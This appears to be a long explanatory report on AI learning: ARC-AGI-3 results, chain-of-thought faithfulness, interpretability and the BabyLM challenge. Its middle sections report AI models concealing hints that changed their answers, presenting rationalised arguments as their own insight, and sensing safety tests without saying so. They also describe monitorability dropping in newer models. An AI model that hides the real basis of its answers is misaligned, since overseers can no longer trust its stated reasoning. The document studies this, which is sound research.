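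The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite conclusion. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Apparently, software that someone else wrote helped more than any amount of extra reasoning. In a related argument, ARC Prize says its Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. Deciding what to remember is arguably part of learning a game, and Astra did much worse on that part than its 99.9% suggests. The November results fit this view, since Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but slightly behind it with the adapter. Keeping good notes may therefore be a partly separate skill.

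Reaching nearly 100% took both a stronger model and a way to keep its reasoning. With the same two settings, Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 38.3%. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on the private ones, but Sol should have done far better if the software were enough by itself.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those numbers come from different harnesses. The adapter score is more relevant to the critics' claim about AI agents, because that claim is about systems that people can use for work, harness included, and OpenAI ships the same two settings in its products.

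Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two further criticisms, that Astra's record relied on heavy prompt optimisation and that rival developers have no access to the adapter. Neither criticism fits ARC Prize's account, which says that the adapter manages memory, that ARC Prize publishes its testing code, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained 48 points from an adapter of its own.

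### Did Astra learn the concepts?

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. If so, low scores on this benchmark come mostly from levels that a model never finished.

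The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor. Testers earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, so they had little reason to save moves and some reason to hurry through a 90-minute session. Like the testers, models have no information about the scoring, but they can reason at length before every move without lowering their score. People were also far cheaper, at about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses, compared with roughly $340 per game for Astra's 99.9% run. The action count also excludes anything Astra learned in pre-training. The result is strong evidence of data efficiency if only experience with the new game counts, but little evidence of it if pre-training data counts too.

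Players aren't asked to state the rule, unlike in Beger and colleagues' study of grid puzzles. But the levels partly test whether a player has understood it, because a trick that happens to win level 2 will probably fail when level 5 combines the same element with others. Astra's notes suggest that it used explicit rules. In the game with the movable coloured parts, it invented a shorthand to record which cell controlled which part, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours.

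Better evidence comes from a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. Then it added the rules of combat, built a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. A program that predicts the next screen is harder to get right by accident than a sentence about the rules. However, ARC Prize chose these examples because they stood out, and it doesn't report how often Astra's rules were correct.

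Some of the failures in early 2026 may have had little to do with concepts. *DiG-bench* (2026), another benchmark of games with hidden rules, includes an experiment that imitates five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games, averaged 29 steps per level on the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The researchers call this a crude test, and the text versions may be easier in other ways. But the result suggests that large grids and spatial reasoning caused part of the trouble, much as visual errors hid correct rules in the ConceptARC study. The foundation disagrees, arguing that the Duke harness result shows models could read the grids well enough, but success on one game is weak evidence about the others.

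Practice is a more serious worry. Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar computer-generated games. The foundation warned about this at launch and tries to discount such scores, though it has no sure way to detect the training. This matters greatly under Chollet's definition, because a system that has practised on similar games is partly displaying a skill it already had.

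The ability is also far from universal among current models. In ARC Prize's table for October and November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. A model can be good at finding the rule behind examples it is given and still fail almost completely when it has to produce the examples itself.

### One game at a time

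At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. In a job, by contrast, the rules may change halfway through the year, or nobody may agree on what counts as success. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

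The games are also a weak test of lasting learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists learning across games among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, but the official harness carries notes only from one level to the next within a game, and the model's weights stay the same throughout. ARC Prize scores the first attempt at each game, so its results don't measure whether an agent would play better the second time. Later experiments with repeated games try to measure this. An expense checker with Astra's abilities might work out an unfamiliar claims system in an hour, but have to work it out again the next morning unless its harness had saved what it learned.

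## Hint experiments: do a model's stated reasons explain its answer?

In the ConceptARC study, the rule a model stated usually matched the grid it produced. The rule is a faithful explanation only if the model used it to produce the grid, but the model could also have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit.

Researchers look for explanations of a model's answer in the reasons it writes, either in its chain of thought or when someone asks for them. Anyone can read these reasons, but they may be wrong. Researchers also study the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it passes a text through its layers. These numbers produce the answer, but people can't read them directly, and the methods for translating them are new and incomplete. Hint experiments test the written reasons without looking inside the model.

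### One question, asked twice

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B, say. The researcher then asks the same question in a new conversation, but adds that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C. If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect and the researcher sets the case aside. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought from the second conversation acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

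*F* = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint for 50 of them, *F* is 25%. The hinted answer is usually wrong, so the model is unlikely to have switched because it reasoned better the second time.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

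In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic used the same method, with six kinds of hint, to test two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, Claude mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

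### The same test on newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions on academic subjects and the same six kinds of hint. One kind moved the target answer to the first position, which rarely changed a model's choice. The other five added sentences or tags to the question. With these, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, in about a third of attempts. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged each of these five hints, according to two automatic judges.

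| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
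| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

According to Claude's judgements, the models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, and least often acknowledged hints that appealed to authority or to their own earlier choice. This is worrying for office use, where a manager's stated opinion is a more common influence than improperly obtained answers. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

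The two judges disagree most about the professor hint. One judge searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, while the other, Claude, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor in passing and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search but probably not Claude's test. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that the choice of judge can even reverse rankings. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

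The rates are therefore not evidence that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Some of the changed answers may also have had little to do with what the hint said, since adding any sentence can change the answer of a model that was unsure. In those cases, failing to mention the hint would be less misleading than it seems.

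Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young sees this as systematic suppression. But final answers are supposed to be short, and a keyword count doesn't show whether a model suppressed the hint or left it out for brevity. Either way, users who see only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

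### Is a missing reason a false one?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few paragraphs cannot record everything that influenced a model's answer, and reasoning that omits the professor may still describe steps the model used.

They tested this on three small models that left out the hint in at least 80% of the switched cases. They first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it, even though it had not mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also altered a model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step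 that affected the answer.

They also gave the models many attempts at each question. With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the professor at least once. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model's explanations are incomplete, because a model that was hiding the hint would leave it out every time. But a model that acknowledges the hint in only 13% of attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally sees only one. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in tags or visual marks.

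The objection refutes the claim that stated reasoning is mere decoration, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the decisive reason. If an expense checker rejects an expense claim because a manager had called the employee careless, an explanation that cites only the receipt's real flaws leaves out the decisive reason.

Two studies avoid the objection because they planted no hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected answers in which models relied on a blatantly illogical step without acknowledging it, then showed the models their own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned off, identified an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, so it could recognise flaws it had not disclosed. Weaker models did worse, and all the samples were small.

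*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested whether a model's decision can be predicted from its reasoning. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had to decide whether to recommend honesty or deception. Gemini 3 Flash then read the reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and predicted the outcome. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but only about 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception, which is close to guessing.

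### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model produces each fragment of text in a single pass through its layers. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. This suggests that stated reasoning is more informative about hard tasks than about easy ones. For example, a model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without mentioning it, but it is harder for the model to conceal its use of a hint that gives the answer as the remainder when 17 × 23 + 4 is divided by 4, because it first has to work out that the sum is 395 and the remainder is 3.

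Emmons and colleagues found this effect in Google's Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test in October on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time, which reduces the problem of models being unsure of the answer. They also measured how often each model chose the same wrong answer without the hint, and subtracted this from the share of cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it.

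With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hints that needed calculation, it fell to near zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always wrote that it was doing so. The largest remaining difference was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different type of puzzle.

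Dhoot and colleagues point out that their test doesn't show whether a model was unable to work out a complex hint or became less willing to follow it once it had to spell out the steps. Models also differ in how hard a task must be before they need written reasoning. Writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by 44 to 56 points, but Opus 4.8's by no more than 12. As models improve, they may be able to do more without writing anything down.

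Models often wrote out their calculations even when they could have answered without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this habit, and they warn that other training could remove it. They also tested the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 at several stages of its training. After an early stage, in which it learned from worked examples, the model followed many hints but often described giving in to them. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints. However, it was more likely to build an argument for the hinted answer and present that argument as its own insight.

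Monitorability is how well people can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, and it does not always improve with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In some cases, researchers have compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

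The researchers traced which patterns of internal activity led to the answer and found no carrying. The model had followed two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In another text, where the model used the same fact in predicting the year 1995, the researchers replaced it with the fact for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. The pattern was therefore part of the computation.

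Other models use other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, somewhat like moving the hands of a clock.

The mismatch probably arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one, so a model learns to produce that explanation, but nothing in training requires its internal method to match. The explanation is a valid proof that the answer is 95, but it misdescribes how the model found it.

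The same researchers traced a model's internal computation in what amounts to a hint experiment. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. Internally, it divided the suggested 4 by 5, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When they asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, it calculated the root of 64, as its written reasoning said, whatever answer the user suggested. The same model can therefore explain one calculation faithfully and another falsely.

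These tracing methods capture only part of what a model does. The researchers also chose simple examples where they had an idea beforehand of what they might find, so the examples do not show how common such mismatches are.

### Can a model observe its own internal state?

A model could explain itself better if it could observe some of its own processing. Conversation is a poor test of this, because models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their thoughts and can imitate them. So Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a known "thought" in a model and asked the model about it.

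For example, he recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text, which left a pattern that stood for something like "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, he then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It replied before the pattern had influenced its text, so it could not have guessed from its own words.

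Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The experiment can confirm only that the model noticed something and named it correctly. If the model adds that the thought feels intense or out of place, it may be making that up. Noticing an artificial disturbance is much easier than explaining an ordinary decision.

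Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected the planted concept in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on where in the network they planted it, but never named more than 14% correctly. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The model apparently detected something unusual but could not identify it, and supplied a common word. Even the detection rate needs caution, because planted concepts also made Qwen agree to absurd suggestions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

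### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal state themselves. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic posted in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does.

At each position in a text, every layer of the model holds a long list of numbers, written *h*. A small change in *h* affects the model's output from that position on. Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect across a thousand prompts and averaged it:

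*J* = average of (change in final-layer numbers / change in *h*).

Multiplying *J* by the model's current *h* estimates which words the current state makes more likely, now or later. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer. The averaging picks out what a pattern generally leads the model to write, rather than its effect in one particular sentence. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

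When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not written that it suspected a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, some models behaved badly in ways they had not before. In a case like that, the lens reveals a reason that the model did not write down.

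The words in the lens also seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in uninterrupted conversations, but mostly reverted when they removed the patterns that the training had added. This suggests that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to describe itself and to reason silently.

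The lens gives only an approximate and partial view. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, the unit of text a model processes, and many important concepts need several. Its readings of roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. Most of a model's internal patterns are also not ones the model is ready to output as words, so the lens misses them. Finding no suspicious words in the lens is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious is going on.

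### People also invent reasons

Human explanations have similar faults. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an influential account of introspection. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise it, people can detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but then make up an explanation of what it was. Qwen's answers about apples fit the same description. If people are no better than models at explaining their own thinking, unfaithful explanations are no reason to prefer a human worker. Young and Dhoot and colleagues tested only models, so their hint experiments can't show whether people do better.

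One reply is that the professions Forbus listed rely on reasons that others can check, not on introspection. If a human checker says that a receipt has no date, a colleague can look at the receipt and the policy. The reason holds even if the checker's decision was really due to a bad mood. But the same defense applies to machines, because it matters much less whether a justification is faithful when it can be checked completely. When Claude explains a sum by carrying the one, anyone can check the steps, and they are correct even though Claude never took them.

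In some tasks, the stated reasons can be made to determine the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. A company could check spending limits and missing dates this way, but could not easily use it to judge whether a dinner was a reasonable business expense.

Faithfulness matters most when a valid reason is easy to find. Suppose many receipts have small defects, and a checker enforces the rules strictly against one department but lets the same defects pass for the others. Every rejection comes with a true and checkable reason, and none of those reasons reveals the bias. To find it, an auditor has to compare cases, for example by submitting the same claim twice and changing only the department. This is easier with a model than with a person, who might remember the first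 claim. The model will not remember it, provided the auditor also clears any notes its harness has saved.

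## BabyLM: learning language from as many words as a child hears

GPT-6 Astra finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than people, but only after pre-training on an enormous amount of text. Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, train a small language model from scratch on no more words than a child hears. The organisers then test the model's grammar and comprehension.

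### How large the gap is

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, describe the first edition and explain its word limits. Children hear an estimated 2 million to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. By the age of 12 that adds up to between 24 million and 84 million words, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million for the main track. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. More than half of the text they supplied in 2023 was transcribed or scripted speech, such as film subtitles and conversations with children.

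For comparison, Meta's Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times BabyLM's 100 million words. A 12-year-old has heard 24 million to 84 million words, so Llama 2 trained on between about 24,000 and 83,000 times as many. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need roughly 286,000 years to hear 2 trillion words. Tokens are often shorter than words, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

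Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a child hears. If a child hears 100 million words, that implies a training text of 10 trillion to 100 trillion words, which is too high for Llama 2 and could only fit models trained on more text.

### The tests

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A language model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. Guessing would score 50%. A supplement covers dialogue and questions. For example, the answer to a question that begins "Can I" should begin with "you", not "I".

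The comprehension tasks come from two older collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In a second, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The organisers' own small models did no better than chance without further training on the tasks, so entrants may fine-tune their models (train them further) on labelled examples of each task. These examples do not count towards the word limit.

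In 2023, BabyLM also included a test that, like ConceptARC, checks which rule a model has learned. In one task, the model learns to label sentences from examples such as "The big dog barked" (yes) and "A dog barked" (no). The examples fit both a grammatical rule (the sentence contains an adjective) and a shortcut (it contains the word "the"). The model then has to label "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", for which the two rules give opposite answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always takes the shortcut.

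### Results from 2023 to 2026

ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2023, and GPT-BERT won both in 2024. The table compares them with Llama 2, which the organisers ran on the 2023 tests. The tests in the table stayed largely the same in 2024.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% |
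| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86.1% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, came within 2.5 points of the human score on BLiMP. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on the test of which rule a model learns, while Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier research had found that models of a similar design needed more than a billion words before they began to prefer grammatical rules. Better training can therefore replace some of the data a model needs to form the right concept.

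The small models still fall far short of Llama 2, however. In 2024, Hu and colleagues added a test of everyday knowledge, on which guessing scores 50%. Most entries scored close to that, and the best reached 58.4%. The training text may not contain the necessary facts, or these networks may learn grammar more readily than how the world works. Either way, 100 million words were enough for the models to learn most of the grammar in BLiMP but very little general knowledge.

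The third edition limited how many times a model could train on the same text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The best entry averaged 58.4 on a new set of language tasks, and the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, one entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. The organisers also began to measure whether models resemble people, for example by testing whether people take longer to read the words that a model rates as improbable.

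The 2026 edition added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper about a French model, the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%. GPT-BERT scored higher in 2024, but it had no limit on rereading its training text, and the 2026 score is an interim figure from months before the October workshop.

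### Getting more from the same text

ELC-BERT used an existing network design that combines several earlier refinements, but let each layer draw on the output of all the layers before it. Hu and colleagues note that later work got similar scores without this addition, so the underlying design probably mattered more.

GPT-BERT's main innovation was to train a single network both to predict the next word from the words before it, as models like GPT do, and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, as models like BERT do. The network gives its prediction for a hidden word one position early, where a next-word prediction would appear, so it can learn from both kinds of training. A mix of one part next-word prediction to seven parts filling in worked well on a range of tasks. Filling in probably helps because hiding different words each time turns one sentence into many training examples.

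The winning models were also trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT went through the 100 million words more than 450 times and the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, or at least 45 billion and 20 billion words in total. Warstadt and colleagues point out that it processed about as many samples as BERT had, from a text only about 3% as large. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, but in 2025, when the limit was about ten passes, the organisers found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two text-only tracks.

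Recombining text can be a better use of computation than rereading it. Another entry from 2023 built new training samples by joining pieces of text from different contexts, using each piece 40 times. This produced as many samples as a text of 4 billion words would, and the model trained on them did better than one that had read the original samples 40 times.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which was not part of the competition, also examines how to train when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. It considers larger models with stronger regularisation, which makes a network less likely to merely memorise its text, and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models that pool their predictions. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so the study also considers distillation, in which one smaller model learns to imitate the group. BabyLlama, a 2023 BabyLM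 entry, had already combined an ensemble with distillation, and Hu and colleagues report that this outperformed simpler training.

### Ideas from childhood that did not help

The most popular idea has been curriculum learning, which presents text in order of difficulty, as a child might meet it. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it in 2023, ordering sentences by length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, and most found no consistent benefit. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that entries with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than others, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.055). Entries that built in ideas from linguistics scored 7.3 points lower, which is much harder to explain by chance. But the teams chose their own methods, so differences between the teams may explain part of these gaps.

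Difficulty does seem to matter when it is measured by the model's own mistakes. In 2025, the small track's best entry for language tasks concentrated on the hidden words that the model was worst at guessing.

Speech to children has not been essential either. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that realistic child-oriented text has mixed effects on grammar scores. By their count, only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and the 2025 entry that concentrated on hard words used none. One feature of such speech that looks more promising is that adults often rephrase the same sentence several times in a row. A team that added artificial rephrasings to its training text found that these could improve scores.

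Adding images to the training data did not help much. In 2024, three teams entered models that learned from both text and images, and none beat the organisers' own example models. A later model described in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* did beat earlier models of this kind, but its developers found that models trained on images tend to do worse on tests of language alone.

Feedback from a larger model helped a small one a little. In the 2025 winner of the interactive-learning track, the larger model graded stories that the small one wrote. This raised the small model's score on language tasks to 54.4, just above the 54.1 of the organisers' example but well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers have since merged the separate tracks for images and interaction into the main ones, partly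 because so few teams entered.

These failures are weak evidence about what helps children. The organisers supplied images that another program had already processed, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have limited the models' performance. If a network gains nothing from pictures, the reason may only be that researchers have not yet found a good way to train on them.

### Thousands of years of Go

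The gap is also large in learning by trial and error. Forbus estimates that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as much Go as AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players. He says its successor, AlphaZero, trained on less, with 21 million games, or close to 4,800 years of human play.

His figures for AlphaZero imply a person who plays about 12 games every day. At that pace, the person would play some 88,000 games in 20 years, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many. Besides their greater experience, both programs had the advantage of starting with a search routine that people had built for such games.

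Astra needed far less play to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 than AlphaZero needed to learn its games, but Astra could also draw on its pre-training, while AlphaZero learned only from play. The two results therefore don't show that learning by trial has itself become thousands of times more efficient.

The AlphaGo comparison also leaves out the expense and risk of trials. A program can play Go against itself millions of times without harming anyone, but an agent can't submit 21 million expense claims to learn which ones the finance department accepts. *Beyond Scaling* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, points out that an agent's trials in a real workplace are expensive and sometimes risky, and that what the agent learns can go out of date when the software changes.

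### Is the comparison with children fair?

Models have some advantages over children. A child hears most sentences once, while the 2025 rules still allowed models ten passes through the training data. The organisers reply that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes, without evidence, a lot about how children learn grammar.

The word limit also doesn't account for help from larger models. Since 2024, entrants have been able to choose their own training text, and several teams used text that GPT-4 had written. The generated words count towards the limit, but GPT-4's own, far larger training text does not. Some of the apparent efficiency of a small model trained this way may therefore come from GPT-4.

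BLiMP may also be too easy. Bazin and colleagues cite the objection that people can judge a single sentence without seeing an almost identical alternative, so the test sets a lower standard for models than for people. They also cite the objection that a sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning. Warstadt and colleagues answer that linguists invented minimal pairs to reveal grammatical knowledge, and that scores close to the human level reflect real generalisations. The objection about meaning seems weaker than the one about single sentences, because the two sentences in a pair usually mean nearly the same thing.

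Other differences favour children. They see what people are talking about, follow gestures, act, and get replies, so a word count greatly understates their experience. Yet blind children learn language largely without difficulty, as Hu and colleagues note, although sight may speed up learning. Sight therefore cannot be the main reason children need so few words, though touch, action and conversation could still be.

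Children may also be born with a head start. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, so children could not arrive at the right one without innate constraints specific to language. On this view, evolution provided some of the knowledge children need to learn a language, much as pre-training does for a model.

BabyLM is some evidence against this argument, because networks without any obvious built-in grammar score close to people on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. But Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic amounts of text still generally score below people on grammar tests, and children speak well long before they have heard 100 million words, so BabyLM doesn't refute the argument. In any case, an innate head start is only partly like pre-training, because evolution cannot have supplied the vocabulary of English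 or the facts in Llama 2's training text.

If researchers counted computation instead of words, children might not be more efficient than language models. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation partly because, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does.

### Should pre-training count?

Whether in-context learning makes a large model data-efficient depends on what one counts. Suppose that pre-training takes *N* tokens, that the model later learns *k* tasks, and that each task takes *n* tokens of examples. The data per task is then

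*D* = *N*/*k* + *n*.

For a single task, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens make *D* enormous. Spread over a million tasks, they come to 2 million tokens per task, about as many words as a child hears in a year with relatively little speech. Leaving out pre-training altogether amounts to treating *k* as so large that only *n* matters.

Counting only *n* is reasonable for an employer who wants to know how many receipts to show an expense checker before it is useful. The employer did not pay separately for the pre-training, and a human applicant would also arrive with years of experience. If three receipts are enough, it is wrong to say that the system cannot learn that task from little data. But the count does not show that the system learns as a child does.

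It is right to count *N* as well when comparing ways of learning. Children are far ahead by this measure, at least per word, and BabyLM has narrowed the gap mainly in grammar. The total also matters where there is little text. Researchers have assembled only about a million words for some of the languages in the BabyLM organisers' multilingual collection, and there may be no text at all about a company's unwritten habits.

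The BabyLM results also show why the two counts are hard to separate. Charpentier and colleagues investigated whether they could test small models on the comprehension tasks by prompting them, without examples or fine-tuning. They concluded that robust in-context learning does not emerge from so little training text. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for such learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the 100-million-word limit. Large models therefore learn new tasks quickly partly because they were trained on so much text. An employer can benefit from this ability without repeating the pre-training, but nobody has yet built a model that learns new tasks as quickly after training on only as many words as a child hears.

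For an agent, too, *n* needs a wider definition. Wang and colleagues count the labels people have to provide and the actions the agent has to try, as well as the examples it reads. Two agents with the same model can have very different totals, because one may check a plan before acting or reuse a procedure that worked before, while the other learns only by making mistakes. Advice from someone who knows the job can also reduce the number of trials.

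## Advice between players: learning from others

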